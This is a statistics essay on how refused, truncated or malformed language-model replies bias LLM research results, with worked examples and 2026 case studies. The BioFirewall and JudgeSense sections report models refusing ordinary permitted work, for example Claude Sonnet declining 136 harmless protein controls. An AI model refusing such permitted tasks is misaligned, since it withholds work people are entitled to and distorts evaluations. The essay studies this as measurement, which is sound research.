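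Nowak and colleagues ask for the full text of the chosen option rather than its letter, then use a language model to match that text to the option closest in meaning. If no regex finds a final answer, they use the last sentence of the reply, though they rarely needed to. Some option is always the closest, even to a refusal, so a study that adopts this method needs to check for refusals before matching.

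Using a second model may well be the most accurate of these repairs. It is last in the table because its errors are the hardest to predict. A researcher can calculate the effect of a coin toss in advance, but has to check a second model's output by hand to learn how it treats hedges or long replies.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* compares the regex alone with two ways of using a small model, which the researchers trained to decide whether a reply matches the correct answer. They used the model either on every reply or only on those where the regex failed. The figures show how often each method agreed with the marking model.

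| Task | Regex only | Small model where the regex failed | Small model on every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Using the small model only as a fallback brought a fraction of the improvement, because most of the errors were in replies that the regex had accepted. A fallback also means that different methods extract values from different parts of the data. If the regex fails more often in one condition, more of that condition's values come from the model, and a difference between the methods can look like a difference between the conditions. Running the same method on every reply avoids this.

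The choice of second model also matters. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, an untrained Qwen-3 0.6B agreed with the marking model on 50.2% of replies, compared with 88.1% for the regex and 98.6% for Qwen-3 14B.

### What retrying until valid does

Instead of repairing a reply, a pipeline can send the same request again and keep the first valid reply. Suppose a model would answer A or B equally often on some item, all its A replies are valid, and half its B replies fail. Starting with 1,024 runs, the attempts would on average go like this:

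| Attempt | Calls | Valid A | Valid B | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 2 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1,364 | 682 | 341 | 1 left |

A is now the recorded answer in two thirds of the runs, although the model chooses A and B equally often. Retries produce two valid A replies for every valid B reply, so more retries can't correct the imbalance.

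In general, let *a* be the probability that the model would answer A, and let *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> be the shares of A and B replies that are valid. One attempt fails with probability

    f = 1 − a × v_A − (1 − a) × v_B

The pipeline records A if the first attempt is a valid A, or if the first fails and the second is a valid A, and so on:

    P(A recorded) = a × v_A × (1 + f + f² + …)
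                  = a × v_A / (1 − f)
                  = a × v_A / ( a × v_A + (1 − a) × v_B )

With *a* = 0.5, *v*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *v*<sub>B</sub> = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. If A and B replies fail equally often, it gives *a*, so retrying introduces no bias.

Dropping the failures after the first attempt gives the same share, since 512 of the 768 valid replies are A. Within a single item, retrying is therefore equivalent to complete-case analysis but takes more calls. A researcher who drops failures can still report that 25% of runs failed, whereas after retrying only one run in 1,024 has no answer, and the 25% failure rate can't be recovered unless the researcher logged every attempt.

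Dropping failed runs and retrying them can also give different results when a study has several items. Suppose the forum study has 100 mild comments and 100 harsh ones, with ten runs each. The model answers "yes" to 80% of the mild comments and 20% of the harsh ones, so the true share of "yes" answers is 50%. Half of the runs on harsh comments fail, regardless of the answer. Dropping them leaves 1,000 runs on mild comments with 800 "yes" answers and 500 runs on harsh comments with 100, so the share rises to 60%. Retrying replaces the 500 failed runs with new replies to the same harsh comments, which restores their weight and brings the share back to 50%.

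The researcher could get the same correction without extra calls by calculating the share for each comment and then averaging over comments. This works if every comment has at least one valid run. Neither method helps if the model always refuses a comment, or if some answers to the same comment are more likely to fail than others.

### Which failures to retry

After a rate limit, a dropped connection or a server error, *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> are usually equal, so retrying is harmless. Retrying after a timeout is riskier, because timeouts remove mostly long replies.

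A refusal can appear as a server error. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions returned two refusals as HTTP 502 errors, which normally indicate a problem between servers. Ten more attempts on each question also failed, and both questions failed again in two later rounds of the study. A network fault would be unlikely to affect the same two questions in all three rounds. If an error keeps returning for one item while others succeed, researchers should treat it as a possible refusal.

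When replies are truncated, researchers need to raise the token limit for all runs. Retrying under the old limit keeps whichever attempt is short enough to fit, so the results overrepresent brief answers or brief reasoning.

Refusals and malformed replies are part of the behaviour that many researchers want to describe. Retrying after a refusal shows only what the model answers when it does answer. That can be useful to know, but it is a different measurement, and the first attempt should stay in the data as a refusal. Some pipelines also send the parser's error message back to the model and ask it to correct the reply. The prompt is then longer than in the other runs, and the model may change its verdict as well as the format.

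A study that retries such replies should keep the request identical, set a limit on the number of attempts in advance, and never retry a valid answer because it looks wrong. Freyer and colleagues followed these rules. They allowed up to ten more attempts after a failure, stopped at the first reply that parsed, whether or not it was correct, and did not let the gateway switch to another provider.

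### First attempts and retries in a medical test

Freyer and colleagues also published the accuracy before and after retries. They gave 1,273 medical exam questions to 28 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Fifteen used ordinary language models and 13 used decision models, which choose directly among given options. Of 35,644 first attempts, 240 (0.7%) failed, and retries recovered 225 of them. The researchers scored the remaining 15 as wrong. Twelve of these were truncated responses, 11 of them from GLM-5, and three were refusals.

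If failed first attempts also count as wrong, retries raised the accuracy of 15 of the 28 configurations, by 0.08 to 5.26 percentage points. The table shows the top scorer and the five largest gains among the language models.

| Configuration | First attempt | After retries | Gain, in points | Retry calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 89.71% | 94.97% | 5.26 | 319 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low effort | 92.93% | 95.52% | 2.59 | 34 |
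| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | 92.69% | 94.58% | 1.89 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, extra-high effort | 93.79% | 95.44% | 1.65 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low effort | 94.42% | 95.13% | 0.71 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 96.86% | 96.86% | 0.00 | 0 |

An overall failure rate of 0.7% changed the ranking because the failures were concentrated in a few configurations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at low effort ranked ninth on first attempts and third after retries.

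The published figures also allow a comparison with dropping failed attempts. GLM-5 answered 1,142 questions correctly at the first attempt and 1,209 after retries, so at least 67 of its first attempts had failed. It never answered another 11 questions, which brings the total to at least 78 failures. Dropping those questions would have left at most 1,195, for an accuracy of at least 95.6%. GLM-5 therefore scores 89.7% if failed first attempts count as wrong, 95.0% if they are retried and at least 95.6% if they are dropped.

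The first figure applies to a user who sends each question once, and the second to a user who is willing to wait and pay for more attempts. GLM-5's reported cost of $7.25 per 1,000 questions covers only the final attempt at each question, so the second user would pay more.

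## How dropping failed runs biases an estimate

Many statistical packages drop incomplete cases by default, according to the National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), so a researcher may run a complete-case analysis without choosing to.

### Three kinds of missing data

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when a researcher can ignore the process that causes data to go missing, and introduced the term "missing at random". Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random". Little and Rubin's standard textbook, *Statistical Analysis with Missing Data*, uses both terms.

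For each scheduled run, let *M* be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it is valid. *Y* is the answer, and *X* is everything the researcher has recorded about the run, such as the item, the condition and the time. The kinds of missing data differ in what the chance of failure depends on (the vertical bar means "given"):

    Missing completely at random:  P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1)
    Missing at random:             P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1 | X)
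    Missing not at random:         P(M = 1 | X, Y) depends on Y, even for the same X

If a pipeline sends its runs in random order and the disk fills up before the last 50 are saved, those 50 are missing completely at random. Losing them makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Suppose a token limit cuts off 20% of the replies to long comments and 2% of the replies to short ones. If "yes" and "no" replies to comments of the same length are equally likely to be cut off, the lost answers are missing at random. The overall share of "yes" can still be wrong, because long comments are underrepresented in the remaining replies. The researcher can correct this by calculating the share of "yes" for each length and weighting it by the number of comments of that length in the planned runs.

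A model may also add explanations after the JSON mostly when it answers "no". A strict parser then rejects more "no" replies than "yes" replies, even for the same comment. These answers are missing not at random, so weighting by recorded variables won't correct for their loss.

The same failures can belong to different categories in different studies, depending on what the researcher recorded. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on a soft surface. Its missing readings are missing at random only if someone recorded the surface. A researcher who kept no timestamps has a similar problem if the provider tightens its filter halfway through the study.

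The data can show that failures are not completely random, for instance if long comments fail more often. But *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) explains that the data can't distinguish "missing at random" from "missing not at random". That would require the missing answers, so researchers have to argue from what they know about why runs fail.

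### The size of the bias

Let *f* be the share of scheduled runs that fail, *v* the mean among the valid runs and *m* the mean that the failed runs would have had. The true mean *t* over the whole schedule is a weighted average:

    t = (1 − f) × v + f × m

Complete-case analysis reports *v* instead, so its error is

    v − t = v − (1 − f) × v − f × m = f × (v − m)

In *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, Groves and Couper derive the same formula for surveys. They illustrate it with a made-up survey whose respondents spend an average of $201 on clothes in three months.

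| Did not respond | Mean of those who responded | Mean of those who did not | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $201 | $228 | −$1.35 |
| 40% | $201 | $228 | −$10.80 |
| 5% | $201 | $501 | −$15.00 |
| 40% | $201 | $501 | −$120.00 |

Losing 5% of a sample can bias an estimate more than losing 40%, if the 5% are very different from the rest. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between response rate and bias. It adds that bias is a property of a particular estimate, not of a whole survey. For example, if a pipeline loses its longest replies, the average reply length will be too low, but the share of "yes" verdicts may still be accurate.

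Suppose a researcher has a model summarise news articles and wants to know how often it invents a quotation. The prompt tells the model to check every quotation against the article. When a quotation isn't there, the model tends to keep looking for it, and many of these replies reach the token limit. Of 1,000 runs, 200 fail.

| Runs | Number | With an invented quotation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
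| Valid | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Failed | 200 | 80, if they had finished | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |

The researcher sees only the first row and reports 10%, but the true rate is 16%. The formula gives the difference as 0.2 × (10% − 40%) = −6 percentage points.

A confidence interval does not account for this bias. The usual 95% interval for 80 out of 800 is 7.9% to 12.1%, which excludes the true rate. A larger study would not reduce the bias, because the number of runs does not appear in the bias formula. With 100 times as many runs, the interval would shrink to between 9.8% and 10.2% but would still be centered on the biased estimate of 10%.

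A low failure rate limits the bias. If 1% of runs fail, dropping them can shift a percentage by at most one point, but that is a large error for a rare behaviour. If 0.5% of the valid runs show the behaviour and all the failed runs would have shown it, the true rate is about 1.5%, three times the reported one.

### Comparing two conditions

To test whether the instruction to check quotations works, the researcher also schedules 1,000 control runs without it. Only 20 of these fail, all because of server errors unrelated to the article. If the instruction has no effect, the true rate in the control condition is also 16%, and about 157 of the 980 valid control runs (16.0%) contain an invented quotation.

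The researcher compares 10% with 16% and concludes that the instruction reduces invented quotations by 6 points. This reduction does not exist. It would also pass an ordinary significance test, since the 95% interval for it runs from 2.9 to 9.1 points. (A later section calculates how far the failed runs could move the result.)

With *T* for the condition with the instruction and *C* for the control, the error in the difference between two conditions is

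    f_T × (v_T − m_T) − f_C × (v_C − m_C)

The table applies this to several combinations. The gap is *v* − *m*, in percentage points.

| Failed, instruction | Failed, control | Gap, instruction | Gap, control | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | −30 | 0 | −6.0 |
| 20% | 2% | −30 | −30 | −5.4 |
| 20% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | −30 | 0 | −3.0 |

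A comparison can therefore be biased even when failure rates are equal. If 10% of runs fail on both sides, the errors cancel only if the gaps are also equal. Unequal rates do not necessarily cause bias, because a gap of zero causes no error at any failure rate.

*Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials* (Bell, Kenward and colleagues, 2013) simulated 10,000 medical trials in which some patients dropped out. When 30% of each group left, and patients in both groups tended to leave because they were doing badly, complete-case analysis estimated the treatment effect correctly. When 30% of each group left, but treated patients left when they were doing well and control patients when they were doing badly, it underestimated the effect by 60% to 80%. When 20% of one group and 40% of the other dropped out completely at random, there was no bias.

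In an LLM study, a similar reversal could occur if one prompt made the model refuse the nastiest comments and the other made it write overlong replies to the mildest ones. If both prompts failed equally often, a reader who checked only the failure rates would miss the problem.

Even when failures affect both conditions in the same way, the remaining runs may not represent the full set of items. NCEE's *What to Do When Data Are Missing in Group Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), a guide for education researchers, calls groups with this problem "equally unrepresentative". Suppose a study has equal numbers of mild and harsh comments, and a new prompt raises the share of "yes" verdicts by 2 points on the mild ones and 10 points on the harsh ones. The average effect is 6 points. If half the runs on harsh comments fail under both prompts, harsh comments make up only a third of the valid runs,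 and the estimate drops to 4.7 points.

### How a ranking can reverse

When failures cluster on hard questions, dropping them can make the worse model score higher. Suppose two models each get 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Model A always returns a usable answer. Model B fails on 80 of the hard questions, regardless of whether it would have got them right, and answers 8 of the other 20 correctly.

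| | Easy, correct if nothing failed | Hard, correct if nothing failed | True score | Score on valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% | 140 of 200, or 70% |
| Model B | 85 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 62.5% | 93 of 120, or 77.5% |

Model A is better than Model B on both easy and hard questions, but B leads by 7.5 points overall after the researcher drops the failed runs, because most of B's remaining questions are easy.

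Averaging the separate scores for easy and hard questions fixes the comparison, as it did for the mild and harsh comments. Model B gets 85% on the easy questions and 40% (8 out of 20) on the hard ones, which average to the correct 62.5%.

The repair works only if B's failures are unrelated to whether it would have answered correctly. If B runs out of tokens mainly on questions it can't solve, the 80 failures could include all 60 of the hard questions it would have got wrong. All 20 of its valid answers to hard questions would then be correct. Its score on valid runs would be 105 out of 120, or 87.5%, and averaging the easy and hard scores would make the error worse by raising the score to 92.5%.

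In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, one model failed on every version of 23 questions, so it has no scores to average for those questions.

### When the condition changes which runs are valid

Researchers assign conditions at random, or run every item under every condition, so that the groups they compare are alike. Dropping failed runs can undo this because the condition itself can affect whether a run is valid, which makes validity a *post-treatment variable*. In Temkit's study, for example, replies were more often unreadable when the item came without a conversation history.

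Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, describes the same mistake in research on discrimination. In one experiment, researchers emailed election officials a question about voting, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the replies were. But the officials who replied to a Latino name may differ from those who replied to a white name, so the difference in friendliness could reflect the officials as well as the name. Coppock writes that selecting on replies "de-randomizes" the experiment. Seven of the 20 such experiments with legislators in an earlier review had selected on replies.

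The forum study could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a new prompt never changes a verdict but makes the model refuse 200 harsh comments that it used to judge:

| Comments | Number | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered with both prompts | 600 | 360 "yes" | 360 "yes" |
| Answered with the old prompt only | 200 | 40 "yes" | refused |
| Answered with neither prompt | 200 | refused | refused |
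| Share of "yes" among valid runs | | 400 of 800, or 50% | 360 of 600, or 60% |

The model appears to have become more lenient by 10 points, although it has only stopped answering about comments it mostly disliked.

Coppock reanalysed the friendliness of the officials' replies. The original comparison gave a gap of 3.5 points against Latino names, which was not statistically significant. When Coppock counted a missing reply as "not friendly", the gap was 6.1 points and significant. Coppock also tried to bound the effect among officials who would have replied to either name, but the bounds, −66 to +65 points, were too wide to be of much use.

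A researcher studying a model can send it every comment with both prompts, in separate conversations. A study of officials can't do the equivalent, because nobody can tell how an official who got one email would have treated the other. Comparing only the 600 comments that get an answer under both prompts correctly shows no change. If refusals vary between repetitions, the researcher needs several runs per comment and prompt, and even then the result covers only comments that the model judges under both prompts.

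### When dropping failed runs is safe

Complete-case analysis has no bias if failures are completely random. It is also safe in some less obvious situations.

If a study only compares conditions, unequal failure rates don't bias the comparison as long as failures are random within each condition. The NCEE guide stresses this because readers tend to take unequal rates as a sign of bias. For example, a burst of server errors can hit one condition harder without biasing the comparison, provided the order of the items was random.

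A regression is a statistical model that predicts the answer from other variables. The failure rate can depend on those variables without biasing the estimates if, as Hughes and colleagues explain, the chance of a valid run does not depend on the answer once the variables are taken into account. A study of comments in several languages can therefore lose more runs in one language than in another if the regression includes language. The regression must also describe the relationships correctly. If a prompt works differently in Finnish and in English, the regression needs to allow for that.

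There is a useful exception for odds ratios, which logistic regression estimates. The odds of "yes" are the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of "no" answers. Suppose half of all "yes" replies fail under both prompts and no "no" replies do:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Odds ratio | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 400 "yes", 600 "no" | 250 "yes", 750 "no" | 2.0 | 15.0 points |
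| Valid runs | 200 "yes", 600 "no" | 125 "yes", 750 "no" | 2.0 | 10.7 points |

The failures halve the odds under both prompts, so the odds ratio stays at 2.0 even though the answers are missing not at random, but the difference in percentage points is wrong. The exception no longer holds if "yes" replies fail more often under one prompt than under the other. Hughes and colleagues add that it also doesn't hold when the researcher created the yes-or-no answer by splitting a scale, such as a 0-to-100 rating, and the chance of failure depends on the original rating.

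*Complete-Case and Available-Case Analysis, Including Weighting Methods*, a chapter in Little and Rubin's textbook, generally recommends dropping incomplete cases only where they contain little additional information. Failed runs in many pipelines meet this requirement, because they usually have an item and an experimental condition but no answer. Hughes and colleagues explain that when only the outcome is missing, such cases add nothing to a regression unless the researcher has other variables that help predict the outcome.

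### What would a refusal have answered?

The formula *f*(*v* − *m*) assumes that every failed run has an underlying answer that was not recorded. The National Research Council's guide to clinical trials advises researchers to establish first whether a missing value "hides a true underlying value that is meaningful for analysis". In its example, a trial measures immune cells in people with AIDS. A patient who moves to another city still has a cell count, although nobody measures it, but it is doubtful whether a patient who has died has a meaningful count to record.

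A higher token limit would usually reveal the answer missing from a truncated reply, but a refusal may have no answer to recover. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it could not judge someone "based solely on this limited information". If it had no verdict, *m* has no definite value, and neither does the bias.

Training material from ICH, the international body that sets standards for drug trials, similarly distinguishes between a patient withdrawing from a study and a patient dying. It treats withdrawal as missing data, which researchers have to handle in the statistical analysis. Death can determine whether a measurement exists at all, so researchers have to address it when they define the question.

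A researcher can define *m* by specifying the conditions under which the model would have answered. It could be the verdict the model gives when the schema has no option to decline, when the prompt asks for its best guess, or when the provider's filter is off. These verdicts may differ, and none is automatically the model's true verdict. The filter case is the clearest, because the model may well have produced an answer that the filter blocked, but researchers using a hosted model often can't turn the filter off to see it.

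Another way is to ask a question that can be answered without knowing the missing verdicts. In the earlier example with 420 "yes" verdicts, 280 "no" verdicts and 300 refusals, the model approves 42% of all scheduled comments and 60% of those it judges. Both figures are correct, but only the 42% stays comparable when a new prompt changes how often the model refuses. In some studies, the refusals are what the researchers want to measure. A bias test that removes them before scoring can't detect that a model refuses requests about some groups more often than others, a gap that *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) documents.

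## Studies in which failures fell unevenly

Four studies from 2026 report their failures in enough detail to show where they occurred and how much the results depend on how the researchers handled them.

### A bias audit that leaves out refusals

*Refusal Is Not Scored* tested three small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral) on 60 prompts that asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone or working with them. The prompts varied the situation, the person's mental health and whether the person was American or North Korean. Each model received every prompt twice, once with the rating scale in each direction, which gave 360 replies. Another 360 replies came from prompts the paper calls operational, which asked what someone should do, for example about a request for housing assistance.

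Before scoring, a filter removed any reply that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. In the first set it caught 67 replies. The researchers read them and found 63 refusals and four real answers, all about North Koreans, that contained one of the phrases. In the operational set the filter caught 91 replies, and the researchers counted all of them as refusals.

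Every one of the 154 refusals came from Llama 3.1, which had 60 replies for each nationality in each set:

| Llama 3.1 | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio (95% interval) | Answers left, North Korean | Answers left, American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) | 17 | 40 |
| Operational set | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) | 2 | 27 |

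An audit that drops the refusals would compare two operational answers about North Koreans with 27 about Americans, which is too few to draw any conclusion about how Llama treats the two groups. Pooling the three models gives larger samples, but Llama would supply 2 of the 122 remaining answers about North Koreans and 27 of the 147 about Americans, so a comparison of nationalities would partly be a comparison of models.

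### Why putting the refusals back made things worse

The obvious remedy is to score the refusals too. The researchers did this with seven instruments: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. Three of these gave different scores to different replies and had shown more bias in the first set's answers about North Koreans. On all three, including the refusals narrowed the gap between the nationalities.

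The reason is that these instruments treat a polite refusal as an unbiased reply. Suppose a judge flags 40 of the 137 scored answers about North Koreans in the first set and 20 of the 160 about Americans, and then rates every refusal as unbiased:

| | North Korean | American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 40 of 137, or 29.2% | 20 of 160, or 12.5% | 2.34 |
| Refusals included | 40 of 180, or 22.2% | 20 of 180, or 11.1% | 2.00 |

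The group that Llama refused more often gets more "unbiased" replies, so its rate falls further. This lowers the judge's ratio by 14% (a factor of 137/160), whatever the ratio was originally. The actual ratios also fell, from 2.38 to 2.03 with Llama 3.1 as the judge, from 4.96 to 3.78 with Mistral, and from 2.16 to 1.95 with the dictionary Bias-Lexicon.

With refusals included, the ratio for the other dictionary, HurtLex, rose from 0.79 to 1.18 because its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its word list. Without that entry, the ratio with refusals included was 0.77.

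A better judge would not solve this, because a judge rates one reply at a time and the disparity appears only in a comparison of refusal rates between groups. Llama, used as a judge, flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in ten of these the reason it gave was that the refusal itself was unequal service. It gave the same reason for refusals of American prompts. The paper therefore recommends reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias found in the answers.

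### How an apostrophe hid 20 refusals

In this study, the code searched for a straight apostrophe but the model wrote a curly one, so the original search pattern missed 20 refusals in the operational set, all of them replies to North Korean prompts. That lowered the refusal count for North Korean prompts from 58 to 38 and the ratio from 1.76 (58/33) to 1.15 (38/33).

The researchers corrected the pattern used to detect refusals before their main analysis. Otherwise, most of the disparity would have disappeared from the paper, and the missed refusals would have been scored as answers. Of Llama's 22 supposed answers about North Koreans, 20 would have been refusals.

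The study shows that an audit can miss a large disparity, but not how often this happens. Only one of the three models refused anything, and all three were small, compressed versions. Llama's refusals may also reflect sanctions against North Korea rather than nationality as such.

Disclaimers followed a different pattern from refusals. In the first set, 28 of the 160 scored answers about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. A filter that also removed answers with disclaimers would have dropped more answers about Americans than about North Koreans and made the refusal gap look smaller.

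### A judge whose format depended on the wording

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the instructions given to models that grade text. One task has 250 items, each with a query about Covid-19 and two passages, and the model has to say whether passage A or passage B is more relevant. Each item appears with the passages in both orders and under two wordings, which makes 1,000 calls per model.

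Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Given the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of calls and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, so the medical subject alone does not explain the refusals.

The agreement score is the share of pairs with the same verdict under both wordings. The researchers exclude pairs with a refusal, because such pairs don't contain two conflicting verdicts, but they count pairs with a malformed reply as disagreements.

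They reject treating refusal as a third verdict, because a judge that refused everything would then get a perfect score. Combining refusals with malformed output would also mislead by suggesting that Sonnet got the format wrong in 41.7% of calls, when the malformed rate was 22.4% among the 751 calls it did not refuse.

That rate was 32.7% (122 of 373 replies) for one wording of each pair and 12.2% (46 of 378) for the other. The study used five wordings in all, two for each item, and a likely cause of the difference is that two of the five did not require a one-letter answer. For example, one of those two was "Answer A or B", while a stricter wording was "Answer A or B only".

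The study counts malformed replies as disagreements, which made Sonnet look unstable. Sonnet's agreement was 15.8 percentage points lower across wordings than when the same prompt was repeated, the largest drop among the 25 judges on this task. On repeated prompts, Sonnet agreed with itself 68.5% of the time for one wording and 89.3% for the other, close to the 67.3% and 87.8% of replies that were not malformed. This suggests that Sonnet seldom changed its verdict when it gave a readable one. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the drop is not evidence about sensitivity to wording, and they leave it out of their comparisons between judges.

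Dropping the malformed replies instead would have hidden the format problem and removed far more replies from one side than the other. It could also have biased the result if Sonnet mostly wrote long, unparseable replies when the two passages were close, because verdicts on those items are the most likely to change.

### What the refusals leave unknown

Agreement is unknown for 130 of Sonnet's 500 pairs. Its agreement score could be anywhere from 0.486, if all 130 were disagreements, to 0.746, if all were agreements.

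The lower limit implies 243 agreements among the other 370 pairs, or 65.7%, but Sonnet's score in the study's main results is 0.584. The two calculations probably treat some malformed replies differently. If the 0.584 also covers 370 pairs, the same method would give limits of about 0.43 and 0.69, an equally wide but lower range.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat refusal as a post-treatment variable because a new wording can cause it, but wording probably had little effect on Sonnet's refusals. If the 130 pairs are those with at least one refusal, the 249 refusals came from 119 pairs that Sonnet refused under both wordings and 11 that it refused under only one. The refusals depended mainly on the item, unlike the malformed replies, which depended heavily on the wording.

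The researchers also checked whether the three Claude judges got different scores because they had answered different items. They recalculated the results for the 187 items that all the judges answered under both wordings. The estimates changed by −0.008 for Haiku, −0.001 for Opus and +0.003 for Sonnet, so the different sets of items do not explain the gap between the judges.

Haiku's figure is the most informative because Haiku answered the 63 items that the check removed. Removing these items, a quarter of the total, changed its estimate by 0.008, so its result on them differed from its result on the rest by only about 0.03. The items were not unusually hard for Haiku to judge consistently. Sonnet refused to judge most of them, so it is unknown whether it would have been equally consistent.

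### Simulated survey respondents

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested whether models can stand in for participants in the European Social Survey. The prompts described 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries and asked 42 survey questions about each person, for a total of 863,100 scheduled runs per combination of model and prompt. The first-person version asked the model to answer as the respondent, and the third-person version asked it to predict what the respondent would say. Both versions asked for only a single number.

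Wang measured accuracy by correlating countries' average simulated answers with their average real answers for each of the 42 questions. The table shows the median correlation.

| Model and prompt | Rejected replies | Share rejected | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, first person | 619 | 0.07% | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, third person | 71 | 0.01% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first person | 64 | 0.01% | 0.35 |
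| Llama 3.1 8B, third person | 196,067 | 22.72% | 0.17 |

Only 77.28% of Llama's third-person replies parsed, compared with 99.99% of its first-person replies. Pooling the four rows would give a failure rate of only 5.7%. A reader who saw only the correlations might conclude that the third-person prompt halves Llama's accuracy but does not affect Qwen's.

The failures must come from the combination of Llama and the third-person prompt, because Llama had almost none in the first person and Qwen had almost none in the third person. Wang attributes them to the prompt rather than the model, based on Llama's first-person result.

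The rejected replies were of three kinds:

| Content of the reply | Share of all scheduled runs |
|---|---|
| A number outside the scale, up to 1,000 | 5.75% |
| A number beyond 1,000 | 8.25% |
| No digit | 8.71% |

Several simple explanations were wrong or covered few of the failures. The replies were not cut off, since none came close to the length limit and half had 61 characters or fewer. The numbers outside the scale took 2,963 different values, so Llama was not using another question's scale. It may occasionally have copied a number from the respondent's description, but only 2.33% of the rejected values matched one, against 0.94% expected by chance. Wang read the replies and found blocks of code, lists of every number on the scale, continuations of the prompt, and stray numbers followed by a proper answer.

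Some of these replies contain a usable answer, but Wang's parser took the first number it found. Wang tried four other rules, such as taking the last number or the first one within the scale. These changed the median correlation by at most 0.013, less than the typical difference between two identical runs.

This is reassuring about the parser but has little bearing on most of the failures, because only 22.6% of the rejected replies contained any number within the scale. The other 151,693, or 17.6% of all scheduled runs, contained no such number for a different parsing rule to extract.

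### When the cleanest questions give the wrong picture

A researcher with failures like these might keep only the questions that parsed well. When Wang kept only the 19 questions with more than 80% usable data, the median correlation fell from 0.17 to zero.

Most of the failures were on questions with wide scales, such as trust in the police from 0 to 10, where the simulations otherwise do best. Removing these questions leaves few missing answers but a much poorer match to the survey. The original 0.17 is not trustworthy either, because it includes those questions with many answers missing.

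Wang draws no conclusions from Llama's third-person results, so the finding that using first or third person made no difference to individual predictions is based only on Qwen. This is a cautious way to handle the problem, and the paper still publishes the figures for the discarded condition.

Wang doesn't explain why wide scales caused more failures. A parser's range check should accept more stray numbers on a scale from 0 to 10 than on one from 1 to 4, so by itself it would produce fewer failures on wide scales. Both models were small, and Wang ran them locally.

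### Safety tests that models decline to take

Uneven refusals are a particular problem in safety evaluations because models are often most likely to decline the most important items. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) describe a program that checks plans for editing genomes. For comparison, they asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless controls.

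| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, toxin stand-ins | 399 of 482 | 368 of 482 | 0 of 482 |
| Refused, harmless controls | 136 of 362 | 24 of 362 | 0 of 362 |
| Stand-ins detected, refusals dropped | 2.4% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Stand-ins detected, refusals counted as warnings | 83.2% | 83.0% | 0% |
| False alarms, refusals dropped | 0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, refusals counted as warnings | 37.6% | 8.0% | 0.3% |

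If the researchers drop the refusals, Sonnet appears to miss nearly every toxin. If they count refusals as warnings, it detects five out of six toxins but also flags more than a third of the harmless sequences. Opus's detection rate rises from 28.1% to 83.0% when they count refusals as warnings instead of dropping them.

The 2.4% for Sonnet represents two detections among the 83 stand-ins it assessed. Its detection rate across all 482 would be 0.4% if it would have passed every sequence it refused, and 83.2% if it would have flagged them all. The true rate could lie anywhere in that range, even though the researchers know the correct answer for every item.

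Ali and colleagues caution that a refusal is a response to policy and does not show that the model recognised a hazard. But Opus refused toxin stand-ins 11.5 times as often as harmless controls, so its refusals contain information about the sequences. Someone who wants to use Opus as a filter may reasonably count the refusals, but they don't show whether it can analyse a protein.

Other safety evaluations report less detail. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) calculates its pass rate only from runs with a valid decision, but it reports refusals as a share of all attempts, so readers can at least see how much the pass rate leaves out.

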